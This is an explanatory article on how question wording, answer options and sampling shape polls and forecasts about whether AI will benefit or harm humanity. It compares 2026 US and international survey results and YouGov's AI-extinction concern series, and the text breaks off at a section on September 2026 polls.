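# Polls and prediction markets on whether advanced AI will be good or bad for humanity, and how the answer options shape the results

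## How a crowd is asked about AI's effect on humanity

Pollsters, academic researchers and the people who run forecasting sites and prediction markets have all asked large groups whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will benefit humanity, harm it or end it. Their published figures range from under 1% to over 70%. Polls that measure the share of people who worry about AI as a threat to human survival give figures near the top of that range. Superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, typically put the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century below 1%.

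Some of that gap is real disagreement, but much of it comes from asking different people different questions, with different answer options. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warned that survey results depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they sample and when. The review drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI.

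These questions often use three terms. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, though the exact threshold varies between surveys. An AI is *aligned* if its goals and behavior fit what humans want or what is good for them.

### Taking a question apart

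A 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults is a useful example of how to ask the question, though its results are far too old to describe opinion now. Respondents read "Suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day" and then said how good or bad they expected its overall long-run impact on humanity to be. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence, a concept close to AGI, as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. The full wording is in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

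| Answer on offer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| I don't know | 18% |

Twelve percent of Americans chose the last substantive answer, which covers any extremely bad outcome and mentions extinction only as a "possibly". That answer also fits someone who expects a permanent dictatorship in which everyone survives, so it would be wrong to report that 12% expected AI to cause human extinction.

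The words "Suppose that" make the question conditional, so respondents can set aside any doubt about whether anyone will ever build superintelligence. This matters a great deal when they give probabilities. For example, a hypothetical respondent might see a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 10% chance that it destroys humanity if it arrives. That respondent would answer 10% to the conditional question, but only 5% (half of 10%) to "Will superintelligence destroy humanity this century?"

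The question has no time limit beyond "the long run". Elsewhere in the survey, the researchers tested the effect of time limits with a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups get different wordings. Four groups of about 500 people each judged the statement that automation and AI will create more jobs than they eliminate. One group saw no time limit, and the others saw 10, 20 or 50 years. With no time limit, 27% agreed, compared with 21% or 22% for each of the three time limits.

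That is odd if people read deadlines carefully. But when all 2,000 respondents estimated the chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, the share who put it above 95% rose from 7% to 18% to 41%. The two questions have different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people seem to take more notice of a deadline when they can compare it with another.

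The answer menu is the set of answers a respondent may choose from, here five verdicts and an "I don't know". The answer scale is the form those answers take, which for this question was verbal grades. For the arrival dates, respondents chose from seven probability bands, the lowest of which was "less than 5%". Someone who thinks the chance is one in 25 therefore gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is one in a million. Grouping them is harmless in a question about job losses, but in a question about extinction it hides most of what forecasters argue about.

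### What the headline number counts

A headline writer can summarize the same answers in different ways. In the table above, 34% of respondents expected a bad outcome of some kind. If those who answered "neutral" or "I don't know" are excluded, that share rises to 56%. So 12%, 34% and 56% are all correct summaries of the same answers.

A bigger confusion comes from mixing up shares of people with probabilities. "63% see a risk" and "the median estimate is 5%" can describe the same crowd. If 37 out of 100 people put the chance of catastrophe at zero and the other 63 put it at 5%, then 63% see a risk, the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) is 5%, the mean is about 3%, and nobody thinks catastrophe is more likely than not.

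The median and the mean can also differ widely. If nine people out of ten say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 10%. Both are valid, but the tenth person's answer accounts for most of the mean and wouldn't change the median however high it was.

When a question lets people pick only one outcome, the result can depend on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose everyone in a crowd gives extinction a 30% chance and a good future 70%. If they are asked which of those two is more likely, nobody picks extinction. But if the good future is split into three kinds that they consider equally likely, each has about a 23% chance. Extinction is then the most likely option on the list, so everyone picks it, even though nobody has changed their mind.

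### Who answers, and what they stand to lose

A sample poll is meant to represent a whole population. The pollster recruits a few thousand people and weights their answers, counting some more heavily than others so that the mix of respondents matches the country. Weighting made little difference in the 2018 survey, where the share answering "extremely bad" was about 12% with or without it.

An opt-in reader poll does not aim to represent the public. A newspaper, newsletter or social media account asks its audience a question, and readers choose whether to answer. Even ten thousand votes do not make the result representative, because they all come from the same self-selected readership.

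On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people submit probabilities and receive scores for accuracy once the question resolves, meaning that someone decides which answer was right under the question's stated rules. Careless forecasts hurt a person's record, though no money is at stake. Opinion polls don't score respondents' answers, so carelessness has no similar consequence.

A prediction market also gives forecasters a stake in being right. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a study of forecasts about social science experiments, researchers gave each participant $50, converted into points, to trade with. In the yes-or-no market, a contract paid 100 points if a test supported the hypothesis and nothing if it did not. A price of 12 points for such a contract is interpreted as a 12% chance, because someone who believes the true chance is 20% expects to gain 8 points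 by buying, and such buying pushes the price up. Traders on Manifold, a popular market site, use play money instead of cash.

Manifold also hosts plain polls, which are easy to mistake for its markets. Voting is free, and no one settles the results. The resulting percentage is a share of voters, not a market price, so it belongs with the reader polls.

### How wording and options move the answers

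Small changes to a survey question can change the results. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser collected many of the classic experiments in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they added an explicit middle option, the share of respondents choosing it usually rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, but the balance between the two sides stayed mostly the same among everyone else. Adding a middle option to a poll about AI can therefore easily turn "a majority expects harm" into "a minority expects harm" while the ratio of pessimists to optimists barely changes.

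Similarly, offering a "don't know" option leads fewer people to give an opinion when they have no real view. About three in ten Americans gave Schuman and Presser an opinion on an obscure farm trade bill, but only about one in ten gave one when the question let them say they had no opinion. This probably matters a lot for questions about the long-run effects of AI, which most respondents have never had to think about.

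A middle answer and "not sure" can also stand in for each other. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 173* (2025), a June 2025 questionnaire from the American polling organisation, people said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or "equally concerned and excited". Online respondents had no "not sure" option on that question, though they had one later when they rated the risks of AI for society. Anyone without a view on the excitement question had to skip it or pick one of the three answers, and "equally" is the natural choice. That answer probably mixes people who have two strong feelings with people who have none.

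Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser gave one group the claim that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. Another group got the reverse claim, and about 57% agreed. The same bias could also have affected the 2018 AI survey, in which 84% agreed that AI is a technology that requires careful management. People may well have believed this, but no group read the opposite statement, so we can't tell how much of the 84% is due to agreement bias.

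The range of a scale also affects the answers. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked German adults how much television they watched. When the top answer was "more than two and a half hours" a day, 16% chose it. Among other respondents, whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours," 38% reported watching more than that. People seem to take the middle of a scale as normal and place themselves around it. By the same reasoning, respondents who see "one in a million" among the choices learn that tiny numbers are acceptable answers, which they wouldn't learn from a slider from 0 to 100.

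Question order can matter even more. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported the most famous case in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (1950). When pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters, 36% said yes. That rose to 73% when pollsters asked beforehand whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, apparently because people felt bound to be consistent. Pew guarded against this in 2025 by randomising whether respondents rated AI's benefits or its risks first.

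Unpacking an event, which means describing it as a list of its parts, tends to raise the probability people give it. *Support Theory* (Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, 1994) reported that people put the chance that an American death is due to natural causes at 58%. Other people judged the parts separately and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In their theory, each description has some support in a person's mind, and its judged probability is its support divided by the total support of all the descriptions being considered. A description of the whole tends to have less support than its parts combined, because the parts bring to mind things that the whole leaves vague. If that carries over to AI, people should give "AI destroys humanity"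 a lower probability than a list of ways it might do so.

### The pull towards equal shares

Partition dependence is closely related to unpacking, and it may be the most important effect for menus of AI futures. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, proposed that people given a list of possible outcomes start by assigning each an equal share, then adjust towards what they believe but stop too early, so the list itself changes the estimate. Across five studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it. Fox and Clemen also argued that older explanations, such as that listed events come to mind more easily, could not fully account for the bias.

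Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, reran four experiments from an earlier paper on partition priming with 603 Americans. In one, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of a job offer. The median answer was 70% when the wording suggested two outcomes, offer or no offer, and 50% when it suggested ten. Most of the other effects also appeared, though they were generally weaker than in the original paper. There was no clear effect on a question about share prices or on a choice between a certain payment and a larger, uncertain one.

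A simple formula captures the idea. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, modelled a judged probability as a mix of the person's own support for the event and an equal share for every option:

judged probability = w/n + (1 − w)s

Here n is the number of options, s is the person's own estimate, and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards equal shares.

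Suppose someone privately thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence destroys humanity, and w is 0.4. If the two options are "destroys humanity" and "does not", the equal share is 50%, and the judged probability is 0.4 × 50% plus 0.6 × 10%, or 26%. It falls to 19% with three options and 14% with five. With ten options, the equal share is 10%, the same as the private estimate, so the distortion disappears.

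The content of the options matters as much as their number. If there are still five options but three of them describe different ways of destroying humanity, those three receive three equal shares instead of one, and the same person's total for destruction rises from 14% to 30%.

Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, proposed an alternative to the formula: raise each private probability to a power λ, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With λ at 1, people report exactly what they believe, and with λ at 0, they give every option an equal share. The table applies both rules to the invented person who privately gives one option 10% and splits the other 90% evenly among the rest.

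| Options on the menu | Clemen and Ulu, w = 0.4 | Suleymanov, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 21% |
| 3 | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 14% | 13% |

The choice of rule matters little for someone whose private estimate is 10%, but a lot for someone whose estimate is 1%. On a two-option menu, the first rule gives 21% for that person and the second gives 6%. Suleymanov also found, using data from a coin-flipping experiment, that the strength of the pull seems to vary from one menu to the next. The formula is therefore good for predicting which way a menu will push people's answers, but not for inferring what they "really" think from a published number.

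The bias also applies only where people give probabilities. In a poll where each person picks a single answer, the arithmetic of split options described earlier applies instead. Market prices are probabilities of a sort, and Sonnemann and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found that traders do not fully correct the bias, even though they could profit from doing so. Prices drifted towards equal shares in a two-hour laboratory market and in a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football that ran for several weeks. Data from existing markets on economic statistics and horse races fitted the same pattern. Another explanation might cover any one of these results, but the researchers knew of none that covered all four. Traders on these topics had sources such as league tables, form guides and past results to learn from.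 If the bias shrinks with knowledge, as Fox and Clemen found, there is little reason to expect it to be smaller when the topic is superintelligence.

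## Polls that ask whether AI will do more good or harm

Pollsters most often ask the public whether AI will do more good or more harm. The question usually doesn't mention superintelligence or any other future system, so people judge whatever "AI" means to them, which in 2026 is probably chatbots and the news about them. At least seven polls asked Americans some version of the question in 2026, and because their answer options differ, the results give a rough idea of how much the options can affect the answers.

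### The questions and the answers

Pew Research Center asked people in February whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative (*Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026). They could also answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center offered nearly the same options, but asked about the next 10 years and the impact on "the U.S." (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In February and March, 1,330 adults answered that question.

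In a March poll for *The Economist*, YouGov asked whether AI's effects on society would be entirely or mostly positive, entirely or mostly negative, or equally positive and negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, had only three answer options: more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of each.

Other pollsters left out the middle answer. Live interviewers phoned 1,397 adults in March for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked whether AI would do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in "your day-to-day life". Quinnipiac repeated the question in September for a second report with the same main title, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers an October poll of 2,545 adults on an online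 panel and also reports no middle answer.

| Poll (2026) | Effect on | Positive | Middle | Negative | No opinion | Negative answers per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Society | 16% | 31% | 40% | 13% | 2.5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | The US | 17% | 32% | 42% | 9% | 2.5 |
| YouGov, March | Society | 16% | 27% | 47% | about 10% | 2.9 |
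| Gallup, May | Society | 9% | 52% | 39% | – | 4.3 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March | Daily life | 34% | – | 55% | 11% | 1.6 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Daily life | 34% | – | 53% | 13% | 1.6 |
| ABC News, October | Society | 42% | – | 57% | – | 1.4 |

In polls that offer a middle answer, 39% to 47% of Americans are negative about AI and 9% to 17% are positive. In polls that don't, the negative share rises to between 53% and 57%, and the positive share rises even more, to between 34% and 42%. A headline saying that most Americans expect AI to do more harm than good is therefore accurate only for the polls without a middle answer.

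### Where the middle comes from

If Pew and Quinnipiac had asked the same people the same question a month apart, removing the middle answer and "not sure" would have moved 33 percentage points of respondents onto a side, 18 to the positive and 15 to the negative. That is close to an even split, while the people who took a side in Pew's survey were negative by 2.5 to one.

In Schuman and Presser's classic experiments, adding a middle option mostly left the balance between the two sides unchanged, but here the balance changes a lot. One likely reason is that negative opinions about AI tend to be stronger than positive ones. In the October poll, 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society and 2% "extremely" good. The totals were 57% bad and 42% good, so the milder answers tied at 40% each. Similarly, 14% of YouGov's respondents expected entirely negative effects and 3% entirely positive ones.

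If the people who choose a middle answer when offered one are those with mild views, it draws about as many optimists as pessimists. Because there are fewer optimists to begin with, the ratio of pessimists to optimists rises. Taking 25 points off each side of the 57–42 result leaves 32–17, or nearly two to one, though nobody has changed their mind. The large share who chose the middle answer in Gallup's poll is also consistent with this. The poll offered no "somewhat" or "mostly" on either side, so anyone with a slight lean had to overstate it or choose "equal".

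The biggest of several problems with this comparison is that the polls asked about AI's effect on different things. When Pew asked about AI's impact on respondents personally, with the same answer options and 20-year period, 23% were positive and 31% negative. The ratio of negative to positive answers was 1.3, down from 2.5 for society, which is a bigger drop than the one between Pew and Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac's "day-to-day life" is closer to "you personally" than to "society", so the subject of the question could explain the whole difference between the two polls.

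In the October poll, which also covered both subjects, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad.

| Negative answers per positive one | Society | Them personally |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, with a middle answer and "not sure" | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| ABC News, with neither reported | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Even when the subject is the same, the ratio is lower without a middle answer. So the answer options probably have their own effect, and the subject matters at least as much. But this comparison is also imperfect, because Pew asked about the next 20 years and the October poll asked whether AI is good or bad now.

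The difference in dates probably matters less. Quinnipiac's figures barely changed between March and September, and Annenberg's negative share went from 42% in the spring to 39% in June and July, a fall small enough to be sampling error. An effect of the polling method is harder to rule out, because Quinnipiac's respondents heard two options over the phone while most of the others read a list on a screen. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) warns that differences between its October survey and its older telephone results may come from the change of method. Only a split-ballot experiment, not a comparison of polls from different firms, would settle how much the middle option affects the results.

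### Ambivalent or just unsure?

In the Annenberg figures for June and July, 22% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month chose "equal", compared with 39% of light users and 37% of heavy users. Non-users were more often negative and more often "not sure" (15%, compared with 5% of heavy users). If "equal" mainly attracted people with no view, non-users should have chosen it most. So when a poll offers a separate "not sure", the people who choose the middle option seem to be mainly those who see both sides.

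That makes a separate "not sure" option valuable. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about AI, that Pew often offers one because most people don't think much about AI. Yam said the share choosing it reaches the high teens or low 20s in percent on some questions.

Quinnipiac also found direct evidence of mixed feelings in March, when it asked Americans about excitement and concern in two separate questions. It found that 35% were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those add up to 115%, so at least 15% must have been both. A question that makes people choose between the two feelings can't measure this overlap, and it makes the share who are excited look much smaller than 35%.

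Two Australian polls suggest that an "unsure" option can have a different effect from a middle one. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), Australians chose between two statements, and 34% said AI's potential benefits outweigh its risks to society while 64% said the reverse. In Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), 2,010 Australian adults answered a similar question in January with "unsure" as a third option, and 33% chose benefits, 46% chose risks and 21% were unsure. The share choosing benefits is almost the same in both polls, so nearly all of the unsure respondents seem to be people who would otherwise have chosen risks. Perhaps people without a view pick "risks" as the cautious answer when they have to choose. If so, two-option questions about risk overstate how many people have concluded that AI is dangerous.

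### Does the negative lean survive every wording?

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five American surveys in November. He included only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random instead of letting them sign up. Quinnipiac dialled random phone numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels recruited at random, mostly by post. His rule excludes opt-in panels, such as YouGov's, because they can produce badly wrong results. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question and got 3%.

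These are the figures Roser compared:

- Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026): 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, from 3,488 adults in June.
- Gallup: 39% more harm and 9% more good, from 3,270 adults in May.
- Quinnipiac: 55% more harm and 34% more good, in March.
- Annenberg: 39% negative and 18% positive, from 1,320 adults in June and July.
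- The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll: 57% bad and 42% good, in October.

All five have more negative answers than positive ones, as Roser concludes. So do Pew's February survey, YouGov's, and the NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March. In the NBC News poll, 57% thought AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. When asked for their general view of AI, 46% of the same voters were negative and 26% were favorable. Only the question on costs and benefits produced a negative majority, but the ratio of negative to positive answers was similar for both questions (1.7 and 1.8).

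"No matter how you ask" is too strong. In the October poll that Roser used for the effect on society, Americans split 50–49 on whether AI is good for them personally. Quinnipiac's respondents were almost evenly divided on health care, where 43% expected more good and 45% more harm, but on education they expected more harm than good by 64% to 27%. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and 16% a negative one. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas in Annenberg's two surveys where optimists outnumbered pessimists.

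A late-2025 poll, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), is also a counterexample on the general question. Asked whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, 41% of voters said good, 40% bad and 14% neither, while 6% were not sure. Five months earlier, "good" had led by 48% to 28%. Naming a familiar product probably brings to mind something useful, whereas plain "AI" might bring to mind job losses or worse. Voters could choose a middle answer or "not sure", so the wording of the subject seems to have affected the results more than the answer options did.

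In 2026, more Americans were negative than positive about AI's effect on society, whatever answer options the polls offered. But whether a poll finds that a majority expects harm depends on those options, and so does the ratio of pessimists to optimists, which ranges from 1.4 to 5.8 across Roser's five surveys alone.

Views also vary with how much people use AI. YouGov found that 39% of regular AI users expected positive effects on society and 26% negative ones, while about 60% of people who had never used AI expected negative effects. In Annenberg's summer survey, heavy users split evenly, at 29% each. Because people who dislike AI also avoid it, these surveys can't show whether using AI makes people view it more favorably.

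### Has opinion become more negative?

Pew has the longest series, having put its concerned-or-excited question to Americans every year since 2021.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The middle lost ten points and the excited lost five, and concern gained 14. Since then almost nothing has happened, despite three years of rapid progress in AI. (In 2021 Pew used slightly different wording, about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but it treats the results as one series.)

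Other questions show a larger recent rise in negative views of AI than Pew's does. The share of Americans telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup's "more harm" figure rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. Pew's "more concerned" share rose by two points over about the same period.

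The answer options may explain some of this. Someone who was already a little more concerned than excited can become much more concerned without changing their answer to Pew. Quinnipiac's results could shift more, because 18% of respondents had no opinion in 2025 and only 11% did a year later. Gallup's rise also looks smaller over a longer period, since its figure was 40% in 2023 before it fell. Opinion has hardened over the past year on some measures, but not in all the polls.

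Individuals' answers can also change a lot while the totals stay stable. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, four months apart. The overall result hardly changed, but the correlation between a person's first and second answers on AI's impact on the US was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Many people evidently changed their answers, as one would expect if part of the public decides on the spot. These people are likely to be the most sensitive to wording.

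### The same questions put to AI experts

Differences between groups are easiest to see when the questions are worded the same way. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew asked the same questions of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found through AI conference programmes. It ran both surveys in the second half of 2024.

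Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On Pew's concerned-or-excited question, 47% of the experts were more excited and 15% were more concerned, while 11% of the public were more excited and 51% were more concerned. Asked about themselves, 76% of the experts and 24% of the public thought AI would benefit them personally.

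The 39-point gap on the country's future is larger than any effect of answer options discussed so far, and the options can't have caused it, because both groups were given the same ones. The experts may know more about what AI can do, but many of them also earn their living from it, and people who fear the technology are less likely to enter the field. A positive answer also doesn't rule out worry about disaster, since someone who sees a 90% chance of great benefits and a 10% chance of catastrophe could reasonably answer "somewhat positive".

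### How far the American result travels

The polling company Ipsos surveys 32 countries each year about AI. In its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), most Americans called AI's impact on society today mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. The ratio of negative to positive answers, 3.5, is in line with the other American polls that have a middle answer. Ipsos found similar nervousness in Canada, Australia and Britain, but not in every country.

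Worldwide, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, and often the same people feel both. Ipsos can see this because it asks about the two feelings separately. The regional figures in Ipsos (2026) differ widely:

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
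| North America | 29% | 65% |

The answer options are the same in every region, so they can't explain a 35-point difference in excitement between Asia-Pacific and North America. Some of the difference could come from the samples, because Ipsos mostly surveys people online, and in poorer countries online samples tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. Translation and national habits in answering surveys may matter too. Still, the negative lean that appears in the United States under almost every wording clearly isn't worldwide. Australia is an exception within Asia-Pacific. In November, Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported that 65% of Australians saw more risk than benefit, up from 52% in 2024.

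The link between using AI and feeling positive about it also reverses when countries are compared. Within the United States, regular users are the most positive group, but Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Both patterns can hold if something else about rich countries, such as low trust in companies or having more to lose, makes users and non-users alike more worried than people elsewhere.

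## Polls that ask whether AI could end humanity

Someone who expects AI to eliminate a few jobs and someone who expects it to kill everyone can both tell a pollster that AI will do "more harm than good". Since 2023, pollsters have also asked directly about human extinction. In 2026 polls, the share of Americans counted as worried ranged from 17% to 73%, largely because it took much more to count as worried on some questions than on others.

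### One question since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race". It first asked in early April 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. In YouGov (2023), 19% of the 20,810 adults who answered were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned, 17% not at all concerned and 13% not sure.

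| Date | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 19% | 27% | 46% | 20,810 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 18% | 28% | 46% | 1,000 |
| November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% | 1,989 |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% | 1,112 |

The total share of people concerned that AI could end humanity can obscure larger shifts in opinion. In YouGov (2023), that share fell by only three points between April and November 2023, from 46% to 43%. Over the same period, the share who were not at all concerned rose from 17% to 23%, and the total unconcerned rose from 40% to 47%, overtaking the concerned.

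The rise in 2025 is uncertain because it is about as large as the margin of error. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of about 4 points for the June poll, which means the difference between two polls of that size has a margin of nearly 6 points. But the share of Americans expecting AI to have negative effects on society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. One unusual sample is unlikely to explain a steady rise over several polls, so concern about extinction probably did increase.

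In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The national total also depends on moderates, but if liberals make up 30% of adults, for example, their 19-point rise alone would have added about 6 points to it.

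### What came before the question

The April 2023 question was the last of three. YouGov first asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence, then whether people supported a six-month pause in some AI development. In the pause question, YouGov mentioned that the letter's signatories feared "profound risks to society and humanity". This may have increased the worry people expressed in the final question.

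YouGov responded to the criticism by running a second poll within days. It dropped the question about human intelligence and moved the pause question after the one on extinction. Respondents could also say it was "impossible" for AI to end the human race, which 10% did, and only the others rated their concern. The total who were concerned was again 46%.

That is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. Removing the reference to "profound risks" should lower concern, while asking early in the second poll how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years could easily raise it.

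The second poll included a split-ballot experiment, though it was about the pause. One group got the question alone, another got the original wording, which mentioned the technology leaders' fears, and a third got the original wording and also read that critics thought the letter overstated the risks. Support for a pause was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. With about 330 people in each group, those differences are well within sampling error.

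The difference between the two polls was larger. The original wording got 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. The first poll came sooner after the letter, and its pause question followed one about AI overtaking humans. So the news or the question order may have affected support more than whether people read one side's arguments, both or neither.

Naming a cause of extinction also seems to raise concern. Before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because nuclear extinction is one way the human race could end, but Tversky and Koehler's support theory predicts this pattern.

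The same thing may have happened in March 2026, when YouGov reported that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 45% were not. AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so this figure should be at least as high as the figure for either one, but it was slightly lower than the 43% for AI in June 2025 and far below the 66% for nuclear weapons in 2023. The polls are from different years, but a fall in concern seems unlikely to explain all of the gap.

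### Concern and likelihood

Another problem with asking "How concerned are you?" is that the answers mix how likely people think an outcome is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction might be very concerned because even that risk is terrible, while someone who sees a 30% chance might have decided that there's no point in worrying. A third person might say "very concerned" just to show that they oppose human extinction.

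The second April 2023 poll allows a partial test, because YouGov asked about both likelihood and concern for nine possible causes of extinction. These are the six for which it reported both figures:

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
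| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Concern about the possible causes of extinction ranges from 25% to 66% and mostly follows how likely people think each cause is. The exception is an act of God, perhaps because some believers expect one without dreading it. Extinction is about equally bad whatever causes it, so if people were mainly reporting how bad it would be, they would have been about as concerned about aliens as about nuclear weapons.

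This doesn't fully answer the objection. People rated how likely each cause was before saying how concerned they were about it, so some may have made their answers consistent, as Hyman and Sheatsley's respondents seem to have done with the reporters. "Somewhat likely" is also vague, and YouGov reported no time limit for the nine causes. Only 18% of the same respondents thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause in the next decade, compared with 51% for the next thousand years, so many of those who called extinction from AI "likely" may have been thinking of the distant future.

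The online magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is 16 points below the share who told YouGov a year earlier that they were concerned. The samples may explain part of the gap, since registered voters tend to be older than other adults and older people worry less about AI ending humanity. But the gap also suggests that quite a few people who say they are concerned don't think extinction is likely. People can reasonably be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so "46% are concerned" doesn't mean "46% expect it".

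### Young people and AI users

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and careless or insincere answers on such panels can badly distort results for young people, as the Holocaust question in the previous section showed.

YouGov's results for other causes of extinction suggest that some young respondents may have clicked at random. The age gaps for asteroids and alien invasion were similar to the one for AI, but there was none for nuclear weapons or world war, which is roughly what random clicking would produce. If half the substantive answer options count as "concerned", random clicks pull every result towards 50%. This raises the low figure for aliens a lot and hardly changes the high one for nuclear weapons.

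But random clicking can't push a group's figure above 50%, and the figure for under-30s on AI was 60%. It's also unlikely that many of them picked the most worried answer every time, because that would have created an age gap for nuclear weapons too. So careless answers may exaggerate the age gap on AI, but they probably don't account for all of it.

Concern was also higher among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often (63%) than among those who never did (37%). This seems to conflict with the more recent finding that regular users are the most positive about AI's effect on society. Perhaps AI users were younger in 2023, or perhaps using AI convinces people that it is powerful, which would make both great benefits and disaster easier to imagine.

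### Different wordings in September 2026

Several pollsters asked about the dangers of AI in September 2026, so their wordings are easier to compare than those of polls taken years apart. The subject was getting heavy news coverage. A researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*).

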